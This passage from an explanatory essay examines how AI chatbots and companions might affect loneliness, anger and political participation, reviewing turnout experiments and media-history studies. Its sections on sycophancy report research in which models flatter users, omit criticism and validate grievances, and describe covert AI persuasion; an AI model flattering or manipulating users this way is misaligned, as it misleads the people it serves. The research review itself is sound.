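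Averages like these may also combine people who react in opposite ways. PsyPost's *Personal crises reduce voter turnout but can spur other political action* describes research in which people who had been through more personal crises voted less but contacted officials and signed petitions more. Different people seemed to account for the two effects: some gave up on politics, while others turned to whatever might help with their particular problem. If lonely people divide in the same way, a rise in loneliness could increase both protest and non-voting, but among different people.

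In an experiment by Bae, participants induced to feel lonely believed fewer political falsehoods, whichever party the falsehoods favoured. This is some evidence against the fear that lonely people will drift towards extremism because they believe anything that flatters their side.

### Being asked and being watched

Surveys can't easily show whether contact with other people causes political participation, because sociable people may be more political anyway, but experiments can. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer sent one of four letters to about 80,000 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary election. In another 99,999 households, which got no letter, 29.7 per cent of registered voters voted. A letter appealing to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. One that also said researchers would check the public voting records raised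 it by 2.5 points, and one that listed the household's own voting record raised it by 4.9 points. The last letter also listed the neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list after the election, so neighbours would know who hadn't voted. It raised turnout by 8.1 points, about as much as door-to-door canvassing does.

Gerber and colleagues explain this by adding duty and reputation to the kind of arithmetic that Olson used. In their model a person votes if

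$$pb+wd+sk+mkd>c.$$

As before, $p$ is the chance that her action decides the outcome, $b$ is what success is worth to her, and $c$ is the cost in time and effort. Among the new terms, $d$ is the satisfaction of doing her duty, $w$ is the weight she gives it, $k$ is her estimate of the chance that others will learn whether she voted, and $s$ is how much she cares about that. The term with $m$ allows for being watched to strengthen or weaken her sense of duty. The letters changed the underlying inclination to vote by about as much among regular voters as among occasional ones, so Gerber and colleagues concluded that $m$ was about zero. Since $p$ is tiny in a large election, her choice depends mainly on duty, the chance that others will know, and cost.

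Loneliness and isolation also affect different terms in the formula. Langenkamp's and Bae's results suggest that loneliness weakens $d$, the sense of duty. Isolation lowers $k$, the chance that others will know, because a person with few acquaintances has few people who might ask whether she voted. A companion that relieved her loneliness might restore some of her sense of duty, but it would not change $k$.

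Gerber and colleagues excluded people who had not voted in the 2004 general election and blocks where more than a tenth of addresses had apartment numbers, so their letters probably reached few apartment tenants. The primary they studied also attracted little interest, which left many people to mobilise. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports that the letter about neighbours' voting still raised turnout in three later elections, but not in the presidential election of November 2008. Many recipients phoned to ask to be taken off the mailing list, and their motive for voting was closer to fear of gossip than to friendship.

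Friends can raise turnout without any threat. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested messages on Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Some users saw a message with pictures of their friends, others saw it without the pictures, and a control group saw no message (Kiderra, 2012, *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*). The experiment sent about 60,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Nearly all of this indirect influence passed between close friends, who were likely to know each other in person.

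Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the test on Facebook at the 2012 presidential election. The messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among those assigned to see them, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.44. Each close friend assigned to see the banner at the top of the page raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points. Since people had about five such friends on average, Jones and colleagues estimated that for every person the messages mobilised directly, about two more voted because of a friend. They put the total at 270,000 votes. The effect on each person was very small, and the total was large only because so many people use Facebook.

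A personal request to vote seems to raise turnout far more than a mass message. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied Outvote, an app whose users chose friends to text before the 2018 midterm elections. The app randomly skipped about one friend in twenty, which provided a comparison group. Among people who would get a text only if the app didn't skip them, a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. The plausible range is wide, from 1.2 to 15.3 points, but mass texts and emails typically raise turnout by less than one point.

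### Could a chatbot do the asking?

Chatbots were asking people to vote before large language models became common. One of them, Resistbot, helped Americans send messages to their representatives. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) found that when Resistbot reminded its users to vote and told them where and when, turnout rose by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Similar tests in 2018 had found smaller increases. The 2019 figure equals the effect of Michigan's plain appeal to civic duty, but people who sign up for a political chatbot are probably easier to mobilise than people who use a chatbot for company.

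Campaigns have since begun to use newer systems. Before a state Supreme Court election in Wisconsin, two organisations had an AI assistant text undecided voters and offer to answer their questions about a liberal candidate's record, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) states its main finding in its title, but persuasion in a single conversation may not last or lead to action. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), registered voters' opinions hardly changed when researchers exposed them to covert AI persuasion.

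In terms of the formula for voting, a chatbot can appeal to a user's sense of duty and make voting easier by finding her polling station. It can't easily make it more likely that people she knows will find out whether she voted, and nobody is disappointed if she tells the chatbot she'll vote and then doesn't. A company could build a chatbot that looked up its users' voting records and told their friends, but the angry calls from Michigan suggest that people would object. The chatbot could better use its influence by suggesting that she text three friends about the election herself, since the request would then come from a person.

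Collective action takes more than a reminder. People also need to know that others share their problem. If several tenants in a building told the same chatbot about their rent, the company running it would have that information, but telling each tenant about the others without permission would betray their confidence. A neighbour can mention her own rent letter without betraying anyone, and she can also help set up a meeting.

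### An estimate of the effect on turnout

If AI use made a further 5 per cent of adults persistently lonely, and Bae's three-point gap were entirely an effect of loneliness, turnout would fall by 0.15 percentage points (0.05 × 3). One letter about civic duty raised turnout in Michigan by about twelve times as much. In a country with a million eligible voters, the fall would mean 1,500 fewer votes. If the missing voters would have split 60 to 40 between two candidates, the margin would change by only 300 votes.

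Five per cent is already a large assumption. Oxford Political Review's *From Loneliness to Narcissism* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 13 per cent of people in the European Union felt lonely most or all of the time, so another five points would increase that group by more than a third. The table varies the inputs, and its last row doubles both the size of that group and the voting gap.

| Extra adults made persistently lonely | Gap in voting | Share of the gap that loneliness causes | Fall in turnout |
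|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | Half | 0.015 points |
| 5% | 3 points | Half | 0.075 points |
| 5% | 3 points | All | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 3 points | All | 0.30 points |
| 13% | 6 points | All | 0.78 points |

In the experiment where regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely. If AI use made every adult lonelier by that amount, turnout would fall by 0.17 to 0.41 percentage points, based on Langenkamp's Dutch and German figures. This estimate of the effect of loneliness alone is more likely to be too high than too low, because it assumes that the link between loneliness and voting is entirely causal and that everyone uses AI as heavily as the participants did.

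Lost contact could easily affect turnout more than loneliness does. If 5 per cent of adults each lost a friend who would have texted them to vote, and such a text raises the recipient's chance of voting by 8.3 percentage points, turnout would fall by about 0.4 points. The ends of Schein's range give falls of 0.06 and 0.77 points. Nobody has measured how many such requests AI use prevents, so this calculation shows only that the loneliness estimate could miss most of the effect.

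The effect on local groups is even harder to estimate, because losing one organizer can keep many people from taking part. If twenty households face a rent rise, perhaps only one includes someone who would organize a meeting. If she spends her evenings with a chatbot instead, the other nineteen have no meeting to attend, however sociable they are. People who never use AI can also drop out when a friend who used to bring them along stops calling. A comparison of voter turnout between users and non-users would miss all of this, and much of it wouldn't show up in turnout at all.

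Companions could also raise turnout by reducing loneliness. If they ended the persistent loneliness of 5 per cent of adults, turnout would rise by 0.15 points by the same arithmetic. Protest would probably fall, since lonely people demonstrate more in both Langenkamp's and Bae's data. Judging by the American data, petitions and boycotts would fall too.

Suppose a companion relieves loneliness but replaces some human contact, lowering each by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the links in Langenkamp's European data are causal, the share of users who vote would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, while the shares who sign petitions, contact politicians or demonstrate would each fall by between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Because few people demonstrate, that would mean losing about one demonstrator in fifty.

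## Emotional comfort and the motive to act

According to the third premise, a chatbot can also keep the tenant at home by soothing her anger, even if it leaves her social ties intact. On this account, a political event upsets someone and the distress motivates her to act, but comfort eases the distress and so weakens the motive.

Any step in this sequence can fail. The event may not upset her. Distress may make her despair instead of acting, the comfort may wear off overnight, or she may go to the meeting out of duty whether or not she is still angry. The link between distress and action has considerable support. Van Zomeren and colleagues found a correlation of .49 between felt injustice and collective action.

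That correlation allows a rough estimate of how much a chat could lower someone's inclination to act. Suppose, hypothetically, that an evening's chat lowers a person's anger by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation were entirely due to anger increasing the inclination to act, that inclination would fall by 0.3 × .49, or about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the average to about the 44th percentile. The true fall would be smaller if protesting also makes people angrier, which that research does not rule out.

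### Coping with politics

Many of Hillary Clinton's voters hated the result of the 2016 American presidential election. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019) studied reappraisal in six samples of Clinton voters, 1,552 people in all. Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to feel less bad about it. A Clinton voter might tell herself that the result wasn't so terrible or wouldn't last long.

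In the weeks after the election, 140 students at Berkeley rated how much they had used reappraisal to manage their feelings about it. Those who had used it more had protested, donated and volunteered less. The researchers found the same pattern in another sample, which they followed until late January 2017. In March, participants in two more samples watched news footage about Donald Trump. Those who reappraised while watching felt less negative emotion, and those who felt less negative emotion intended to take less action. In June, the researchers assigned some viewers to reappraise and compared them with a control group. Reappraisal lowered negative emotion, and less negative emotion again went with weaker intentions to act.

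Because the June experiments randomised reappraisal, they are good evidence that it makes people feel better about politics. The evidence that feeling better leads people to do less is still partly correlational, because the experiments did not randomise emotion. People who care less about politics may both stay calmer during the footage and plan fewer protests.

Ford and Feinberg, with three other colleagues, later studied ordinary political news in *The Political Is Personal* (2023), which reports four studies. PubMed files a notice about the paper under "Retraction of Publication", but the notice, *Correction to Ford et al. (2023)* (2023), changes only the third author's university affiliation.

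| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Diary study | 198 | Reported on daily political events for two weeks (2,167 reports) |
| Diary study | 811 | Reported on daily political events for three weeks (12,790 reports) |
| Experiment | 922 | Researchers varied exposure to day-to-day politics |
| Experiment | 1,277 | Researchers varied how people managed their emotions about politics |

In both diary studies, political events regularly provoked negative emotions. These emotions were associated with worse psychological and physical well-being, but also with greater motivation to volunteer, protest or otherwise try to change the system that had provoked them. People often tried to manage their emotions, and those who reappraised the events or distracted themselves felt better but were less motivated to act. The experiments provided causal evidence for the same conclusions. According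 to the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, participants watched clips from programmes such as *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *The Rachel Maddow Show*, and either responded naturally or used a strategy such as reappraisal or distraction.

This work is better evidence for the premise than the election study, because it included Republicans and independents and covered everyday political events instead of one historic defeat. The result for distraction also matters, because a companion might take the tenant's mind off the rent just as well by talking with her for an hour about her sister. But the main outcome was how motivated people felt, and many people who feel motivated to volunteer never do. Van Zomeren's averages for behaviour were well below those for intentions.

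More recent research by Walker, Son and colleagues, *The Emotional Cost of Political Engagement*, linked engaging with politics to large and frequent swings of feeling rather than a lasting bad mood. People with larger swings were more anxious. The research drew on 1,788 reports from 259 people in two studies, one of which covered the eight weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020.

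If political anger comes in short bursts, a companion available at any hour could matter more than one used once a week. The tenant was most likely to knock on a neighbour's door in the first hour, which she spent typing to the companion. Short bursts also weaken the case against the companion, because some of her anger would have faded by eleven anyway.

### Ways round the trade-off

Ford thinks people can protect their health and stay politically active. One way to do both is emotional acceptance, which means treating an emotion as a natural response to a stressful situation instead of trying to get rid of it. According to the Toronto researchers, acceptance tends to predict better mental health without reducing action. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford also suggests joining a group that values political action, cultivating hope or compassion, or using reappraisal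 to get through the day while remaining aware of the anger. Some students at the school in Parkland, Florida, where a gunman killed 17 people in 2018, said they wanted to stay angry so that they would keep campaigning on guns, but Ford calls staying angry a heavy burden to carry for long.

The emotional burden of politics is a reason not to treat every comforting conversation as a loss to political participation. An organiser who can stop thinking about a bad council meeting may still be organising in five years, while an angrier colleague may give up after one. The diary studies lasted two or three weeks, so they could detect a drop in motivation on the day someone felt better, but not whether feeling better helped people stay active for years longer.

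A chatbot could follow Ford's advice by telling the tenant that her anger makes sense and asking who else might share it, without trying to calm her. Whether chatbots do this or suggest reappraisal instead depends on how developers train them and what users ask for.

### What chatbots do to anger

Ford's participants had to do the reappraisal themselves, which takes effort. *Managing emotions in the age of political polarization* points out that reappraisal is slow and difficult during a distressing event and may fail when people are highly aroused. It adds that reappraisal in politics can amount to rationalising the status quo. A chatbot removes much of the effort, since it can offer the tenant a milder view of the rent rise when she is least able to think of one herself.

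Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, tested this kind of help on 1,208 employed Americans. Each wrote at least 80 words about a recent incident at work that had angered them, then exchanged five rounds of messages with a supposed expert in managing emotions. The expert was always an AI, although about half the participants believed it was human. It tried to help everyone see the incident differently, and for some it also named their emotion and told them it was legitimate. Those participants rated the AI as more effective than the others did, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that they were also less angry.

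A reply that calls the tenant's anger justified may help calm her down, even though it sounds like encouragement to act, because validation seems to make the reappraisal that follows easier to accept. Li and Shih did not include a group that had no conversation, so they can't tell how much of the anger would have faded anyway. They also didn't ask whether participants still meant to complain to a manager, although they note that anger can lead people to confront unfair treatment.

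Complaining can bring relief even if nobody suggests a new way of looking at the problem. Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, had 150 people vent to a chatbot and in a journal, a week apart. Venting to the chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear, but it didn't make people feel significantly better supported. Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, gave 279 people similar AI-written replies and led some of them to believe that a human was writing. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups, and this time both felt better supported. If chatbots relieve people about as well as human listeners appear to, someone with a grievance has one less reason to seek out a human listener, who might share the grievance.

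In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-5.6, a recent model, replies to people who are upset. They gave it nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored the replies for *soothing* (comforting the user), *reframing* (offering another way to see the situation) and *endorsing* (agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame).

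Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80 per cent of replies and each reframing behaviour in at least 68 per cent, but the endorsing behaviours appeared in only 19 to 40 per cent. The model was more soothing in the role of a therapist or a friend than it was by default. As a therapist it also reframed more and endorsed less, while as a friend it reframed less and endorsed more. People who were venting got more endorsement than people who wanted advice.

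The therapist's replies therefore contain more of what Ford linked to inaction, while the friend's contain more of what might sustain a grievance. Companion apps usually offer friends and lovers, so they may calm their users less than a plain assistant would. Ordinary raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, and they noticed only 60 per cent of the endorsements that clinically trained raters agreed on. A company that relied on users' ratings could therefore shift its product from calming people to agreeing with them and see no change in its scores. Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post, so their findings may not hold for a month of evening conversations.

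A chatbot's advice can also lead people to treat a grievance as a private matter. In *How AI wants us to manage our anger*, an essay on the site Transforming Society, Monrad (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to questions about anger at work. ChatGPT advised people to be constructive, to think of their careers and not to vent to colleagues, and it suggested the human resources department or a mental health professional if the anger persisted. Monrad observes that the answers left out workers' rights, unions and collective protest. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so current answers may be better. Still, advice to keep quiet around colleagues is especially bad for someone with a shared problem. It may spare her some awkwardness, but colleagues learn that they have the same complaint by hearing each other make it.

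### Contentment and protest

Friendly treatment can reduce the demand for change even when the people being friendly concede nothing. Tamar Saguy and colleagues reported this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). In a laboratory experiment, members of a weaker group talked with members of a stronger group, which would later divide credits between the two groups. When they talked about what the groups had in common, the weaker group expected a fair share, but the stronger group was no more generous than usual. In a survey, Arab citizens of Israel who had more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to support social change less.

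Later research has found the same tendency, but it is weak. When Nils Reimer and Nikhil Sengupta pooled studies of disadvantaged groups in 2023, contact with the advantaged group correlated with collective action at only about −.06, which explains less than 0.5% of the variation in collective action between people. The parallel with companions is also loose, because the tenant's chatbot doesn't belong to the landlord. A letting agency that answered complaints with a warm, patient chatbot would fit Saguy's finding better.

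Comfort can also make people more content with a whole political system. In communist East Germany, most people could watch West German television, but hills and distance cut off most of the Dresden district. Many scholars assumed that the broadcasts had undermined the regime by showing viewers how much better life was in the West. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) tested this assumption with formerly secret surveys of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults. An East German institute conducted the surveys between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell.

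A direct comparison of viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\text{effect of watching}=\frac{\bar Y_{\text{elsewhere}}-\bar Y_{\text{Dresden}}}{\bar D_{\text{elsewhere}}-\bar D_{\text{Dresden}}}$$

where $\bar Y$ is average support for the regime and $\bar D$ is the share of people who watched West German television. About 98 per cent of those who answered the question elsewhere watched it at least occasionally, compared with 32 per cent in Dresden, so the bottom of the fraction is about 0.66. On a four-point scale of attachment to East Germany, a regional difference of about 0.14 points therefore implies that watching raised attachment by 0.14/0.66, or roughly 0.2 points.

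The method works only if no difference between Dresden and the other districts, apart from television reception, affected support. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in consumer spending, housing, health care and how it voted in 1946. East Germans also moved to another county only about once in a lifetime, so few could have left Dresden to get better television.

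After adjustments for people's backgrounds, watching West German television raised three measures of support for the East German regime by about 0.2 to 0.25 points, or 11 to 15 per cent by the study's estimate. Entertainment seems to explain the effect, as viewers were 0.4 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with what they could do in their free time. Kern and Hainmueller cite Lazarsfeld and Merton's 1948 essay for the idea that the media offer an escape from daily life. They also considered whether news of unemployment and drug abuse had put East Germans off the West, but found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on attachment to West Germany.

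In Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015), the political scientists Kern, Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal report that counties with West German television were neither more nor less likely than others to see protests in the revolution that followed. If contentment prevented protest, those counties should have had fewer protests. The researchers mapped 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, using police and secret police records along with published sources, and adjusted for more than twenty differences between counties. The result held before and after the fall of the Wall, and for the first protest in each county.

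Perhaps the entertainment calmed viewers while the news told them about demonstrations elsewhere, and the two effects cancelled out. Or perhaps a shift of a fifth of a point in an attitude mattered little once large crowds were on the streets. Either explanation weakens the case that comfort prevents action, since television made people more content without detectably keeping them at home. Even if users of AI companions were happier with their government in a survey, that would be poor evidence that they would protest less. Television also made a large difference to East Germans' evenings because they had few other amusements, and a companion may make less difference to the tenant, who already has more entertainment than she can watch.

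### When a companion confirms a grievance

A sycophantic companion may agitate people rather than calm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was at fault, the models disagreed with the forum 51 per cent of the time.

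To see how this affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict and an AI's reply to it, then answered as if the conflict were their own. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of messages. The table compares people who got a sycophantic AI with people who got a non-sycophantic one, on seven-point scales.

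| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again, which helps explain why training on users' approval produces sycophancy. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* covers a later version of the research with more than 2,400 participants. The Decoder reports that, in that version, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply removed the effect.

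These quarrels were with friends, partners and relatives, so applying the findings to politics takes some guesswork. A chatbot that agrees with a tenant could make her more certain that her landlord has wronged her, which would give her more reason to act. But she also has to get on with her neighbours. If the chatbot has persuaded her that she was entirely right in an argument with one of them about his music, she is less likely to apologise to him and less likely to talk to him about the rent.

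A user's mood affects how much a model agrees with them. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, had seven models judge posts as if a third party had written them, then reply to the same posts as if the user had. On posts from a forum about personal conflicts, the models left out 28 to 46 per cent of the criticisms they had made of the supposed third party. Most left out more when they had information about the user's emotional state, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

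The models often did this evasively, neither judging the user's conduct nor openly approving of it. The people most likely to use AI for company therefore get the least criticism, but they often get noncommittal sympathy instead, which is more likely to leave a grievance unchanged than to inflame it. Claude's chat logs show that models sometimes go much further and validate users' stories of persecution, though only in a tiny share of conversations.

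In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues studied 3,285 people across four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. Chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect, but participants enjoyed them less and thought they were biased.

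Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that standard models, without instructions to be sycophantic, had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. They ran a broader test in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how far to support a public policy and how much to contribute to a common fund. Participants first stated their leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. A version instructed to flatter more brought them together less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no conversation.

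Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the AI to drive people apart. People seem to have learned something from the arguments and allowed for the flattery. This doesn't contradict the result from Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. A sycophantic companion could be worse than a candid one and still leave people less extreme than they would have been alone. However, few of the thirty decisions involved anything like a rent rise that had made somebody furious.

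### Calming, venting and inflaming

A chatbot *calms* the tenant if it changes how she sees the rent rise or takes her mind off it. In *private venting*, she lets her anger out and feels better for a while, but her view of the landlord stays the same and nobody else hears about it. The chatbot *inflames* her if it agrees that the landlord is greedy and dishonest and leaves her angrier or more certain than before. The table gives the likely results of each, which are predictions, not findings.

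| Response | Voting | Protest | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calming | Little change | Less likely | More likely |
| Private venting | Little change | Less likely while the relief lasts | Little change |
| Inflaming | Slightly more likely | More likely, if she has people to protest with | Less likely |

Voting should change least, because it depends heavily on a sense of duty and on whether other people will know, and because elections rarely fall when people are angriest. Protest depends more on anger. But if a tenant knows none of her neighbours, making her angrier may only lead her to send her landlord an angry email, because her grievance is still a private one.

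The best case for calming people is that it may help them compromise. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* tested whether training in reappraisal changes support for conciliatory and aggressive statements, and cites earlier suggestions that reappraisal can help in long-running conflicts. A tenants' group eventually has to negotiate, and a member who can't bear to hear the landlord's side may be a liability when it does.

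Disagreement, like calm, may help. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a September 2025 study in which American partisans talked politics with a chatbot that represented their own party or the other one. Conversations reduced polarisation when they defied partisan expectations, with the chatbot from the user's own side disagreeing or the one from the other side agreeing. A companion that presents itself as the user's ally and always takes her side can offer her only the expected kind of conversation.

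One conversation can combine all three responses. The first reply to the tenant agreed that the rent rise sounded unfair, assured her that anyone would be upset and moved on to notice periods. If GPT-5.6 is typical, chatbots soothe and reframe much more often than they endorse blame, so an ordinary chat is more likely to calm users than inflame them. Inflaming is more likely when a chatbot plays the role of a friend or when developers have trained it hard on user approval.

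### Experiments with political causes

A direct test would have people discuss a political grievance with a chatbot and then measure what they do about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) comes close, although its chatbots tried to persuade people rather than comfort them. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each to one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. In the treatment group, an AI model spent about seven minutes trying to get each person to sign. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address.

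The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The second study also compared eight strategies. The most effective, which let the AI combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. Stirring up emotion also worked, but less well than planning. Giving people information about the issue was the least effective way to get them to sign, at 16.2 points, though it was among the best ways to change their opinions.

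Planning worked at least as well as emotion, so a chatbot that takes away some of the tenant's anger may still leave her with a reason to act. Her chatbot mostly gave her information, and it might have done more by asking which evening she would visit the flat below. The effects on signing were also largest among people who already supported the cause, and she already thought the rise was unfair. But the participants were taking a paid survey, the researchers assigned them a cause, and signing a petition takes a few minutes, while a tenants' meeting takes an evening.

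A smaller set of results is less encouraging. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), chatbots described immigrants and other residents as one group, as two groups within a larger one, or as separate groups. These descriptions mostly had no significant effect on people's willingness to give or act on immigrants' behalf, or on how many signed up by email. In one planned comparison, however, describing everyone as one group increased willingness to act. Talking about a shared identity may have little effect unless the chatbot also asks for something specific.

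Researchers could test whether comfort from a chatbot weakens the motive to act by recruiting people who are already angry about something that also affects their neighbours, such as a rent rise or a closed clinic. One chatbot would help them see the problem differently, another would only listen, a third would take their side, and a fourth would say that their anger made sense and suggest someone to talk to. A control group would have no conversation. The researchers would then record who came to a real meeting the following week. A questionnaire straight after the chat wouldn't be enough, because a tenant who feels calm at the end of a chat may be upset about the rent again the next evening.

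## What television and social media did to participation

An evening with the chatbot uses up the tenant's time and may keep her from local news, whether or not it calms her down. Under the third premise, both are reasons people drop out of politics. Television took up far more of people's evenings than chatbots have so far, and researchers have had decades to study its effects. Putnam blamed television for the decline of American civic life but had little evidence that it was the cause. Economists have since found better evidence by looking at where television arrived first.

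### Comparing places that got television early and late

Comparing heavy television viewers with light viewers is misleading because the two groups also differ in age, health and work. When a new medium reaches some places years before others, researchers can reduce this problem by comparing how turnout changed in each place.

Suppose one county gets television in 1950 and its turnout falls from 50 per cent in 1946 to 46 per cent in 1954. A similar county has no television until 1955, and its turnout falls from 49 to 47 per cent over the same years. Turnout fell two points more in the first county, so the estimated effect of television is a loss of two points. Comparing the changes removes any permanent difference between the counties and anything that affected both equally. A shock that hit only the first county, such as a factory closing, would still distort the estimate, so the method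 requires many counties and a reason to think that the timing of television's arrival had little to do with politics.

Commercial television began in the United States in 1941, but the government soon banned new stations to save materials for the war. In 1948 the regulator found that stations were interfering with each other and stopped issuing licences until 1952. Large, rich cities still got television first, but their signals travelled about 100 miles, so rural counties nearby got it early too. Newton County in Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, received Chicago's stations as early as Chicago did. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) therefore compares rural counties that happened to be near a big city with similar counties that weren't.

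In simplified notation, the model is

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_{rt}+\gamma\,TV_{it}+\beta X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is turnout in county $i$ in year $t$, and $TV_{it}$ is the number of years since television reached the county. The term $\alpha_i$ covers whatever is permanently different about the county, and $\delta_{rt}$ covers whatever happened across its region that year. $X_{it}$ stands for measured characteristics such as population and income, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for chance. The number of interest is $\gamma$, the change in turnout for each year of television.

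Gentzkow estimated that turnout fell by 0.136 percentage points per year of television. In off-year elections, when Americans elect members of Congress but not a president, it fell by 0.196 points a year, or about two points per decade. In presidential years the estimated fall was 0.067 points a year and not statistically significant. Gentzkow also split the counties into thirds by population, income, education and three other characteristics, and estimated the effect separately in each third. The estimates showed turnout falling with television in all eighteen groups, and the fall was statistically significant in seventeen.

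Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that by 1970 television had lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 points in off-year elections and 3.1 points in presidential ones. That is about half of the off-year decline since the 1950s and a quarter of the presidential decline. The direction of the off-year effect is much more certain than its size. Other reasonable versions of the model gave 4.1 to 9.5 points for off-years and 1.3 to 6.2 for presidential years, so Gentzkow advises a great deal of caution about the totals.

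### Lost time or lost news

Television could have kept people from voting by taking up their time or by leaving them less informed. Lost time is the less likely explanation, because voting takes perhaps an hour every two years. It also takes as long in a midterm year as in a presidential year, so if television had made people too busy to vote, turnout should have fallen by similar amounts in both.

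News fits the pattern better. Early American television carried very little news. Until 1963, the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the text of a national newscast would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Network radio had about seven times as much regularly scheduled news. Television could cover a presidential campaign, but a station whose signal reached many congressional districts had little time for any one of them. Newspapers covered congressional races, but people were reading fewer newspapers.

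Gentzkow used a national survey from the 1952 election and adjusted for differences between people and places. He found that people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who said they had voted for a member of the House of Representatives, those in television counties were 34 points less likely to be able to name their candidate. In the whole sample, 49 per cent could. The survey was a single snapshot, so it is weaker evidence than the turnout figures, and the estimate is imprecise.

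Gentzkow further tested whether television reduced turnout because it lacked local coverage. If so, the effect should have been largest in markets split into many congressional districts. Television did reduce off-year turnout more in those markets, and the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. But voters there should also have known less about their candidates, and the survey showed no sign of that.

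Television therefore seems to have first affected American voters by replacing things they used to read and listen to. The tenant's chatbot would have a similar effect if she used to learn about rents from the local paper and no longer reads it, but not if she never read the paper.

### Television that carried the news

Norway's parliament was alarmed by American television, and in 1960 it set up its own service, modelled on the BBC. Mountains and scattered villages slowed the building of transmitters, so some places waited two decades for a signal their neighbours already had. In *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, Sørensen (2016) compared turnout in municipalities before and after television arrived, and found that television caused a modest rise.

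Surveys of the same Norwegians at three successive elections help explain the difference from America. *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), a summary from BI, the Norwegian business school where Sørensen works, reports that television replaced radio as a source of political information but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions. People also became more interested in politics and discussed it more face to face. Turnout rose by a comparable amount in local elections. Television covered little local politics, but Norwegians could still read about it in their local papers.

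When Norway allowed commercial cable television in 1981, the result was closer to America's. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell as cable spread, and that people in areas with cable came across less political information in the media. Cable thus lowered turnout in a country where another kind of television raised it.

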